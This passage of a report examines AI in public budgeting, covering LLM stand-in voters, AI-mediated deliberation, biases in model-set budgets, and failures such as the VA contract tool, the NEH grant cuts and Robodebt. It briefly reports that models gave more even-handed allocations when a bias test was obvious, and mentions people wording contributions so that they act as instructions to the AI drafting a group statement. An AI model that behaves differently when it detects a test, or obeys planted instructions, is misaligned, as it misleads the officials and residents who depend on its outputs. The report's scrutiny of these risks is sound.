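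Separate evidence is needed to show whether the process makes people more willing to accept decisions. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to audit how the local NHS bodies that preceded integrated care boards made decisions. The criticisms seem right to me only as reasons to ask for more than the four conditions.

 A budget model that failed even those four would be hard to defend.

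### Language models as stand-in voters

Some cities let residents vote on how to spend part of the local budget, a process called participatory budgeting. Many residents don't vote, so researchers have tested whether language models could predict what they would choose.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment in which 180 university students in Zurich voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs. The students chose from 24 city projects, each costing 5,000 or 10,000 francs. The researchers then had two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, cast 180 votes each. In one version, they told the model only to act as a student in Zurich. In another, they also gave it a description of a real student's district, interests and attitude to cost.

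The table compares each model's overall ranking of the projects with the students' ranking. On the researchers' scale, 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column converts this score into the share of project pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Stand-in voters | Agreement with students | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 | 70% |
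| GPT-4 Turbo with descriptions | 0.54 | 77% |
| Llama 2 | −0.04 | 48% |
| Llama 2 with descriptions | 0.12 | 56% |

The best result was well above the 50% expected by chance, but the match with individual voters was weaker. When each voter picked five projects and GPT-4 Turbo was given a description of the student it represented, the two shared roughly two picks, compared with about one for random picks.

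Without descriptions of the students it stood in for, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured transport projects, especially for cycling, perhaps because it relied on a stereotype of students. With descriptions, it voted for projects that matched a student's district and interests more often than the student did. The real students gave around half of their votes to other projects. A city that relied on these stand-ins would treat its residents as more selfish than they are.

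The layout of the ballot also affected the models' votes. Reversing the list of projects changed Llama 2's ranking almost completely. GPT-4 Turbo was less affected by that, but reversing the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. Each vote came with a convincing explanation, so an official reading them one by one would not have noticed the problem. People can also be sensitive to the order of a list, but the students' experiment did not test this.

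These models date from 2023, and today's are far stronger. Later studies have used newer models for different tasks, so they don't show whether the ballot effects have gone away. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, tested models including Llama 3.1 on 24 online votes, each with about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. In one version, they removed the votes and gave the models only the project descriptions and the voters' age, sex and education. The models sometimes chose better projects without the votes than with them.

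That is less impressive than it sounds. A model given the votes has to add them up and compare costs. An ordinary program does this without error, but language models of that generation often got it wrong. A model without the votes may only have picked out projects that nearly everybody likes.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used better information about each person. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers compared pairs of policies drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates. Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues trained six models on some of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The models generally predicted better than assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. Adding the predictions to a small random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of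 what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

This could make consultations cheaper, since a council could ask each person about 10 projects and predict their views on the other 50. But "all the participants" means everyone who volunteered, so the experiment cannot show how well the models would predict the views of people who never take part. The six models, which include GPT-3.5, are also old.

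In a more promising use of AI, people still vote, and language models write the rules that turn their votes into a list of funded projects. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) tested such rules on more than 600 real cases from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The new rules generally gave voters more of what they wanted than existing rules did, and were about as fair. A council could publish such a rule before the vote and let anyone check the result.

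### Can AI help people agree?

The best-known attempt to use AI in discussion is the "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of democratic debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a group write down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts a statement that they might all support. The members then criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Its developers trained it to maximise the group's approval.

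In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the 2024 AI system's statements to those by human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together afterwards. However, *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate, which a well-written statement does not replace.

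An AI system that seeks approval may write statements too general to set a budget, such as "good hospitals and decent homes for all", because nearly everyone can approve of them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 discussions in which AI agents representing simulated people drafted a policy on AI safety. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget between four priorities.

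They then ran 5,947 budget discussions with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured each simulated person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chooses 25% for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

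People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them plainly, so Cara's trick might not have worked here. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence. None of these advantages depends on how good a person's case is, so a resident who could afford a better agent, or knew how to instruct one, might get more of the budget.

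Gudiño-Rosero studied a cruder way to gain influence, in which someone words a contribution so that it works as an instruction to the AI writing the group's statement. Lobbyists also try to influence ordinary consultations, but their letters cannot control the officials who read them.

Anthis and colleagues also asked 746 Americans to try three ways of setting a budget for AI safety and to rate their satisfaction out of 10.

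| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Being interviewed by an agent that then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Being interviewed by a single AI that wrote the budget | 6.1 |

People rated having their own agent in the process about as fair as speaking for themselves. But one participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Participants did not hold a discussion with other people in any version of the process. When the researchers asked them to compare an agent with a human discussion, they split about evenly.

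Participants' preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Some of this change would probably have appeared if the researchers had asked the same question twice without a discussion. Whatever the cause, a model that learned people's preferences before the discussion would have learned budgets that differed from the ones they chose afterwards.

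### How do models divide a budget by default?

A language model will produce a budget even if nobody tells it what the public wants. In April 2026, *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany between 72 headings in 12 areas. It ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, all older models by then, six times each per country.

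The table compares the models' average with rough figures for actual European social spending. The last column shows what each area would get if every heading received the same amount.

| Area | Actual spending | Models' average | Same amount per heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | about 15% | 7% |
| Health | 25–30% | 19% | 15% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | 6% | 8% |
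| Employment | 5–6% | 11% | 10% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 9% | 10% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. That may be partly true, but the test could have produced much of the pattern. The instructions mentioned housing shortages in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the figures for actual spending leave out. If we count only the five areas in the table, health gets about 31% of the models' budgets and 32% of actual spending, so that gap almost disappears. The pensions gap remains, at 25% against 49%.

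The number of headings may matter even more. Housing had seven headings and pensions had five, so a model that spread money fairly evenly across headings would seem to give housing high priority. An official who split "hospitals" into ten headings and left "homes" as one might shift billions to hospitals without stating a view on either.

The models' budgets also differed from each other. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion in a budget of $390 billion. DeepSeek's share for health ranged from 7% to 24% over six runs with identical instructions. If a finance ministry accepted any one of these answers, its priorities would depend on its choice of supplier or on chance.

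Small changes in how applicants describe themselves can also affect how much money AI gives them. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by asking them to divide $10,000 between people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. With five applicants, an equal share would be $2,000. People whose troubles had an outside cause, such as losing a job when sales fell, got $469 more on average than people who had made a choice that went wrong. Among people with a stigmatised problem such as heavy drinking, those who said they were getting treatment got $795 more than those who didn't.

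Many people would make similar judgements, and some would defend them. But if a government has decided to house people according to need, whatever caused that need, a model could depart from the policy without anyone asking it to.

Lukk also found that the models behaved differently when a test was obvious. When applications differed only in names that suggested the applicants' race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount. When the applications also differed in other ways, as real ones do, the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. These gaps are small, but the increase suggests that officials should test models on realistic bids.

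A model's bias can also change the priorities of the people it is supposed to learn from. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues asked people to divide a city's budget between four areas before and after talking to a language model with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. People moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own politics, as Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán note in their summary of the results. If a government used such a model to interview the public, the answers might partly reflect the model's slant.

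### Would people accept the result?

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this in Germany in 2019, using the European Union's budget, and published the results in 2020. They showed 572 people the same pie chart of EU spending. One group read that politicians had decided the split, another that an AI system had, and a third that an AI system had proposed it and politicians had passed it. Participants then rated the decision on scales from 1 to 5. The table compares the two arrangements involving AI with politicians alone.

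| What people judged | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair and appropriate | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Whether it would achieve the EU's goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Whether they accepted the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

Because the budget was identical, people were reacting to who had decided it. They gave politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens have a say, and the score fell further when AI was involved. The participants were volunteers, most of them with degrees, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. The description also promised "optimal results" without saying what the system would optimise, which might reasonably have made people suspicious.

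Later research has had similar findings. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports three UK studies in which people wanted AI to have much less weight than politicians, experts or citizens. They preferred AI to advise, and thought it less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) cites a study in which more than 60% of people would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. It is hard to know what 25% would mean in a real budget, because if ministers usually accepted the AI's proposals, its influence would be far more than 25%.

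*Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% of more than 2,000 UK adults surveyed for the innovation charity Nesta trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. These answers also depend on framing. *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (University of Exeter) describes a hiring experiment that varied whether people judged AI or human recruiters first. Considering AI first could make people more doubtful about the human recruiters.

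Acceptance is also a poor test of a budget's quality. People might reject a fair allocation because a machine proposed it, or accept a bad one because the interviewer was polite.

### A prediction is not consent

AI could still greatly improve public involvement. Few people have time to read a spending review, but many might spend 20 minutes with a system that explained it in their own language and answered questions. The Treasury gave ministers a screen that showed the tax cost of their choices, and could give the public something similar. Residents could add £1 billion for hospitals and see that this meant fewer homes, or about £35 more in tax for each household.

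AI may also help people accept decisions they disagree with. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of policy problems, and displayed them next to predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display found the process more legitimate and trusted it more, even though every decision went against what they had wanted. This could be valuable after a hard budget, but a government could also misuse it to make people feel better about a decision they had no chance to change.

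The same display could push people towards one answer. Someone who supports "more money for hospitals" may oppose it once the question includes the £35, then support it again if waiting lists are included too. Both facts are relevant, and no wording is completely neutral. Officials can at least word the question differently for different random groups and publish how much the answers change.

Cheaper interviews won't reach everyone, either. A tenant who works nights and distrusts the council may ignore a chatbot as readily as a paper form. A model could fill the gap with answers from people of the same age in the same area, but those people had the time and trust to reply, and their views may differ from the tenant's for that reason. Nobody would see from the final figures that the tenant was missing. A council would do better to use some of the savings to visit a random sample of people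 who hadn't answered and pay them for their time.

Even a perfect prediction of how people would vote is no substitute for their taking part in the decision. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a woman would vote to close her local clinic to pay for new homes. She has still not agreed to the closure. She might have used her vote to bargain for a bus to the next clinic, or changed her mind after talking to a neighbour who relied on this one. She could campaign to reverse the decision if she regretted her own vote, but she may not even know about a vote that a model cast for her.

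Councils could learn from predictions without using them to allocate money. Before its next participatory budgeting vote, a council could have a model predict the result, keep the prediction secret until voting ended, and then compare it with the actual result. The neighbourhoods where the model was most wrong would be good places to start the next consultation.

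## What went wrong when software cut or limited public spending?

A government that wants quick savings may not wait to consult the public. In 2025 American officials used language models to help choose contracts and grants to cancel. Earlier, Idaho and Arkansas had used formulas to limit disabled people's care, and Australia had used simple arithmetic to claim back benefits. The older cases are still useful because courts and a royal commission examined them closely, and because many of the worst faults had little to do with how advanced the software was.

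### The veterans' contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is responsible for the health care of more than 9 million veterans and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit then run by Elon Musk, sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care. He started on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day, according to ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation that later obtained the code.

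The tool ran each contract through a language model twice, first to extract facts such as the contract's number and total value, and then to classify it as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. Each time, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Some OpenAI models at the time could take in more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

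Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. The instructions didn't explain how to tell the difference, which contracts the law required, or what a reasonable price would be. They also didn't cover the VA's staffing. The department had a hiring freeze and aimed to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 workers, yet the tool flagged more than 500 contracts because staff could supposedly take over the work.

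Some of the tool's mistakes were obvious. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases already held the correct figures. It flagged internet services for VA offices because it classed them as too far removed from patient care. For another contract, the first pass returned "not found" in every field, but the tool treated the contract as administrative work and flagged it too. That contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

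Lavingia thought he had added one set of instructions after a colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly. The revisions therefore pushed the tool towards flagging more contracts.

The final list had more than 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One maintained a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments, and another provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. It isn't clear that the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, but he said that people reviewed each contract before the VA cancelled it. He also said that VA staff later corrected the false values.

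Outsiders needed more than a year to find out how many contracts the VA had cancelled. VA officials put the number at nearly 600. In June 2025, two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, in a letter that drew on an analysis of more than 650 contracts (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). The inspector general eventually counted 435 terminated contract actions, plus 100 that the VA had terminated and then reinstated, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026).

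The inspector general also found that the VA had misinformed Congress. In May 2025 the department reported ending 446 contract actions worth $120.9 billion, but 78 of them had never ended. It valued one contract at more than $21 billion when the true figure was about $74 million. VA officials blamed a dashboard that miscalculated and employees who didn't understand contracting terms, rather than the AI tool, which had also inflated values.

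The 435 terminated actions were worth about $1.1 billion over their full terms. The VA says it saved more than $1 billion, but the inspector general doesn't treat the $1.1 billion as savings because it includes money the VA had already paid. That figure also leaves out the cost of ending contracts early, which was about $10.6 million for 117 settlements.

According to the VA, the cancellations did not harm care. About 86% of the terminated actions were for consulting services, so the final cuts look less reckless than the tool's list. Some were still mistakes. For example, the VA ended a contract for auditing the invoices of companies that do disability examinations, then reinstated it about six months later.

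### Humanities grants and a one-line question

DOGE staff used a chatbot more directly at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship and public history. In April 2025 the agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The agency has nothing to do with health or housing, but a court examined these cuts in unusual detail.

Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). The agency's staff rated each grant for its links to DEI. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and fit into 120 characters.

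Judge McMahon (2026) writes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and that neither he nor his DOGE colleague read the grant applications. The words "at all" in the prompt made it easy for ChatGPT to answer yes, as it did for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

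Some scholars had rearranged their work around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, says the agency required her to take a year's leave from her job to work on a book. It then cancelled her $60,000 grant before the grant period began.

Scholarly associations and writers sued, and the case made public the spreadsheets, the prompt and Fox's sworn testimony. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to make them, because Congress had given power over grants to the agency's chair, advised by a council of private citizens.

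Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. PBS reported that McMahon rejected the argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The agency had begun to restore grants by the end of June, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

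### Idaho's care budgets

Medicaid pays for long-term care as well as medical treatment. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities can use it to live in the community instead of an institution, and the state sets each person a yearly budget for support. An assessor recorded what the person could do and what help they needed. A budget tool then turned this assessment into a dollar figure, using weights that analysts had fitted to past spending. The tool worked much like the NHS hospital formula, but it calculated a budget for each individual.

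In 2011 Idaho changed the tool, and many people's budgets fell sharply. When they asked why, the state refused to show them the formula, calling it a trade secret. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued in 2012, and the case grew to cover about 4,000 people.

The lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula. When developing it, analysts had discarded about two-thirds of the records they had meant to use because entries were missing or made no sense. In the state's own tests, the tool also gave different results in different regions, and no one could explain why.

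Cleaner data would have helped, but even a formula that is correct on average can give individuals the wrong budget. Suppose two people give the same answers to the assessor, but one needs $30,000 of support a year and the other needs $50,000 because of something the form doesn't cover. The formula would give both $40,000. This matters less in the NHS formula, which funds whole areas, but in Idaho it would leave one person $10,000 short, so the state needed a good way to hear individual objections.

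In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled in March 2016 that Idaho's tool was too unreliable to set people's budgets fairly, and that using it violated their constitutional right to due process. The state's notices had not properly explained why budgets had fallen, so people could not tell what to challenge. Courts had ordered the state to restore budgets while the case continued. Under a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new system, but developing it took years longer than planned.

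### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas used Medicaid to pay for help at home for elderly and disabled people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of help they would get. The state then replaced that judgement with an algorithm. Nurses still asked each person questions, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

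Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. The new system gave her 32, although her condition had not improved. Other people gained hours, and the state argued that the algorithm was more objective than nurses, who might treat similar people differently. Consistency was a reasonable aim, but the software did not apply the state's own rules correctly. One version left out problems related to diabetes. Another error gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

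These errors came to light only after Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, took the state to court. Its clients described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and being stuck in bed. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected the people who had sued. The following May, Judge Wendell Griffen struck the system down because the state had not given the public proper notice before introducing it, a ruling that would have applied even if the code had been correct. Arkansas moved to a different system in 2019.

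### Robodebt's averages

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that period. From 2015 the government compared benefit records with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each two-week period. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, not AI.

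Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

| Each fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | While unemployed (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
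| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She had reported everything correctly and owed nothing, but the system would have claimed A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year usually don't.

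To disprove the debt, she might have had to find payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had closed. The government had effectively moved the burden of proof to her. If she didn't reply, it could treat the average as her income and start collecting the debt.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it. The royal commission into the scheme later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims.

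Government lawyers advised officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. Ministers approved the plan without a proper account of that advice, and the 2015 budget included about A$1.7 billion in expected savings from a package of welfare measures that relied heavily on the plan. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, and the rulings were not published, so other people with the same kind of debt didn't learn of them.

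In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was unlawful. It stopped relying on averages alone, and in 2020 it promised to repay people. A class action settlement the following year added A$112 million in compensation. In July 2023 the royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that it had cost the government more than it saved. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

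### Which faults would better models remove?

A current language model could read a whole VA contract and would probably recognise that a hospital needs ceiling lifts. A good coding tool might also have found the errors in Arkansas's software. But some faults were in the law, the deadlines or the data, and a better model would not have fixed those.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Would a better model remove it? |
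|---|---|---|
| Reading only the first pages | Veterans' contracts | Yes |
| Inventing contract values | Veterans' contracts | Mostly, though officials could have looked them up |
| Errors in the code | Arkansas | Probably, if someone tested it |
| Treating unlike people alike | Idaho | Partly |
| Turning a yearly income into fortnightly pay | Robodebt | No, because the tax figures didn't contain the answer |
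| Acting without legal authority | Humanities grants, Robodebt | No |
| Giving no usable reasons | Idaho | Only if the reasons it wrote were the real ones |
| Fixing the savings first | Robodebt | No |
| Making the other side prove its case | Robodebt, veterans' contracts | No |

Even an accurate model would produce many false alarms if few contracts were wasteful. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. Suppose 2% of them, or 1,520, deserved to be cancelled, and a model caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 1,368 contracts correctly and 3,724 wrongly. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged contracts would be mistakes, even though the model classified about 95% of all contracts correctly. Officials could estimate the error rate before using such a list by having experts check a random sample of flagged contracts, but a two-day project leaves no time for that.

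Reasons are harder to judge than accuracy. Today's language models could write every person in Idaho a clear, courteous letter explaining their budget, but if a regression had already set the figure, the letter might give plausible reasons that had not determined it. People would then appeal against the wrong thing. A useful letter would list the assessment answers that lowered the budget, and by how much, so that the person could point out any that the assessor had recorded wrongly.

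A savings target set in advance changes how officials treat bad news. Once the Australian government had counted on the money from Robodebt, any minister who stopped the scheme would have had to fill a gap in the budget. A housing ministry that promised to save £200 million by using AI to find wasteful grants would be in a similar position. It would be safer to run the tool on a sample and check how many grants it wrongly flagged before entering a saving in the budget.

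The designers of these systems also had to decide how to treat missing information. In Australia, a missing payslip counted against the person who had claimed benefits. At the VA, a contract with every field blank counted as one to cancel. Before Lavingia arrived, some VA staff had at most 255 characters to justify keeping a contract. A government could instead leave the payment or contract in place until an official found evidence against it. That would save less money at first, and a few wasteful contracts would continue, but fewer people would lose help because of a gap in the records.

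### What did automation add?

People made many of the same errors without AI. On 21 February 2025, more than three weeks before Lavingia started, VA officials had to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours. Four days later, DOGE representatives and senior advisers told them to terminate the contracts, even though some reviews were unfinished, according to Military Times. At the humanities agency, Fox's earlier keyword search was about as crude as ChatGPT's answers. Fox searched grant descriptions for words such as "equality" and "melting pot" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

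DOGE also got its savings wrong without a language model. GAO (2026), the audit office that works for Congress, checked the savings that DOGE had published online. DOGE claimed more than $61 billion from 13,476 terminated contracts. For 2,503 of them, worth $27.4 billion of the claim, GAO found no termination on record, according to Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026). One was an IT contract for military hospitals and clinics. DOGE had agreed not to end it but still listed a saving of $1.76 billion.

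Australian officials had used averaging before Robodebt, though less often and with more checking. Staff had looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and automation allowed the government to start about that many a week. An official who had to ring an employer before raising each debt could make only a limited number of mistakes a day, and might have noticed that the averages kept turning out wrong. Removing the phone call saved the government money because it passed the work to people on benefits.

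Automation also made it harder to find someone who could correct a mistake. Before 2016, an Arkansas nurse who thought 32 hours was too few could grant more. After that, the nurse could only tell the patient that the computer had set the hours. The programmers knew how the software worked but had never met the patient, and the state officials who ran the programme struggled to explain its results in court.

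Publishing the code had mixed effects. Lavingia put a version of his tool online in late March 2025, with Musk's approval, and ProPublica reports that some VA contractors then contacted him to ask how to keep their contracts. The tool read only the opening pages of each contract, so companies that knew this could have mentioned patient care there. But publication let outsiders see how crude the instructions were while the VA was still reviewing contracts.

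Software can also leave better evidence than people do. ProPublica's experts could read Lavingia's instructions line by line, and McMahon could read the question Fox gave ChatGPT next to each answer. If Fox had gone through the list and crossed out the same grants by hand, the court would have had much less evidence.

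## Who answers for a budget decision made by a machine?

In Britain, ministers and named officials answer for a budget decision made by a machine. The law gives the power to spend public money to particular people and bodies, not to software. A minister who accepts a model's proposal has made the decision, just as if a consultant had proposed it. It is less certain that anyone could explain the decision well enough for Parliament, auditors or a court to challenge it.

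Suppose that early in 2027 a Treasury model recommends moving £500 million of capital for 2027-28 from affordable homes to hospital repairs, and the Chancellor likes the idea. The sum is roughly 5% of the housing ministry's yearly capital budget. Going by Shelter's estimate of what Healey's extra £1.5 billion would achieve, moving it would mean about 2,300 fewer households get a social home.

### Parliament grants the money

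The Chancellor can't simply transfer the money from one department to the other. Each department asks Parliament for money in an estimate, which sets out how much it wants to spend and on what. The House of Commons usually approves the main estimates in July, and a Supply and Appropriation Act turns them into law. If ministers agreed the move early enough, both departments could include it in their main estimates. Otherwise they would need supplementary estimates, which Parliament normally approves towards the end of the financial year.

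MPs would see one total fall and another rise, but not necessarily the model's reasons. They hardly ever refuse a spending request. The Commons last cut an estimate in 1919, when it refused the Lord Chancellor money for a second bathroom. Parliament's vote would make the £500 million lawful without anyone having examined it closely.

By convention, ministers account to Parliament for what their departments decide, so the Housing Secretary would face questions about the lost homes, and a committee could ask the Chancellor why hospital roofs came first. Saying that a model recommended the decision would be no better an answer than saying that officials did.

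An American president would have less freedom, because Congress grants money for stated purposes and agencies can move it between accounts only where a law allows.

NHS money goes through a further legal step. Each year the Department of Health and Social Care issues directions under the National Health Service Act 2006 that set how much NHS England may spend. The department presented the current directions to Parliament on 25 March 2026, a week before the financial year began. They also cap administration spending at £2,383 million, so a model that treated the NHS budget as a single pot could propose something NHS England had no power to do.

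On this year's figures, giving the £500 million directly to hospital trusts would raise the capital limit in the directions from £5,028 million to £5,528 million. Spending it through a national programme would not change the limit, because those programmes fall outside it. Anyone tracing the money would need to know which route ministers had chosen. The directions show how the figures add up, but not why the NHS should have that much.

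### The accounting officer's four tests

Each department also has an accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. HM Treasury's *Accounting officer assessments* tells these officers to assess all significant projects and policies against four tests before approving them. The table's definitions come from HM Treasury guidance (2023), and the problems are invented.

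| Test | What a proposal needs | How the £500 million might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | A legal basis, the authority of Parliament and the Treasury, and room in the agreed budget | The housing ministry has already promised some of the money to builders by contract |
| Propriety | High standards of public conduct and respect for Parliament's controls | The model's supplier also sells services to the hospitals that would gain |
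| Value for money | A better result for the Exchequer as a whole than the alternatives or doing nothing | The model left out what councils would pay for temporary accommodation |
| Feasibility | Accurate and lasting delivery, on time | Hospitals can't find enough builders before the year ends |

An officer who thinks a proposal fails a test must ask the minister for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the officer carries out the decision and the minister takes responsibility for it. The officer also sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament.

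Accounting officers have asked ministers for a formal direction when they doubted a prediction. In 2022 the Home Office's accounting officer, Matthew Rycroft, could not confirm that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be good value, because the policy depended on deterring others and the evidence for that was too uncertain. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to proceed. An officer could also ask for a direction if a model's estimate of the benefits of hospital repairs had no good evidence behind it.

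The need for Treasury approval may be a separate obstacle. Departments can approve most spending themselves, within limits the Treasury sets by letter, but they need specific permission for anything unusual. The Treasury issued new guidance on this, *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending*, in April 2026. A scheme in which software awarded grants on its own would probably count as novel, at least the first time.

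The four tests work better for projects than for a choice between departments. The health department's officer would ask whether the repairs were worth doing, and the housing ministry's officer would ask whether the smaller programme could still work. Neither would have to defend the Chancellor's preference for hospitals over homes. That choice stays with ministers, whether or not a model suggested it.

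Afterwards, the Commons Committee of Public Accounts can question accounting officers in public, usually about a National Audit Office study. The government has to reply to the committee's report and publish updates on what it has done, according to HM Treasury's *Public spending*. Under older guidance by HM Treasury (2015), officers should ask whether they could justify any course of action if Parliament called them to account. An officer who didn't understand how the model had valued a hospital roof would find it difficult to justify the resulting budget.

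### Could someone challenge it in court?

A housing charity that objected to the £500 million move could ask for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose well. Judges are especially cautious about national budgets. In 1986 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected Nottinghamshire County Council's challenge to the government's limits on council spending. It held that, because the Commons had approved the policy, judges should not call it unreasonable unless it was absurd or made in bad faith.

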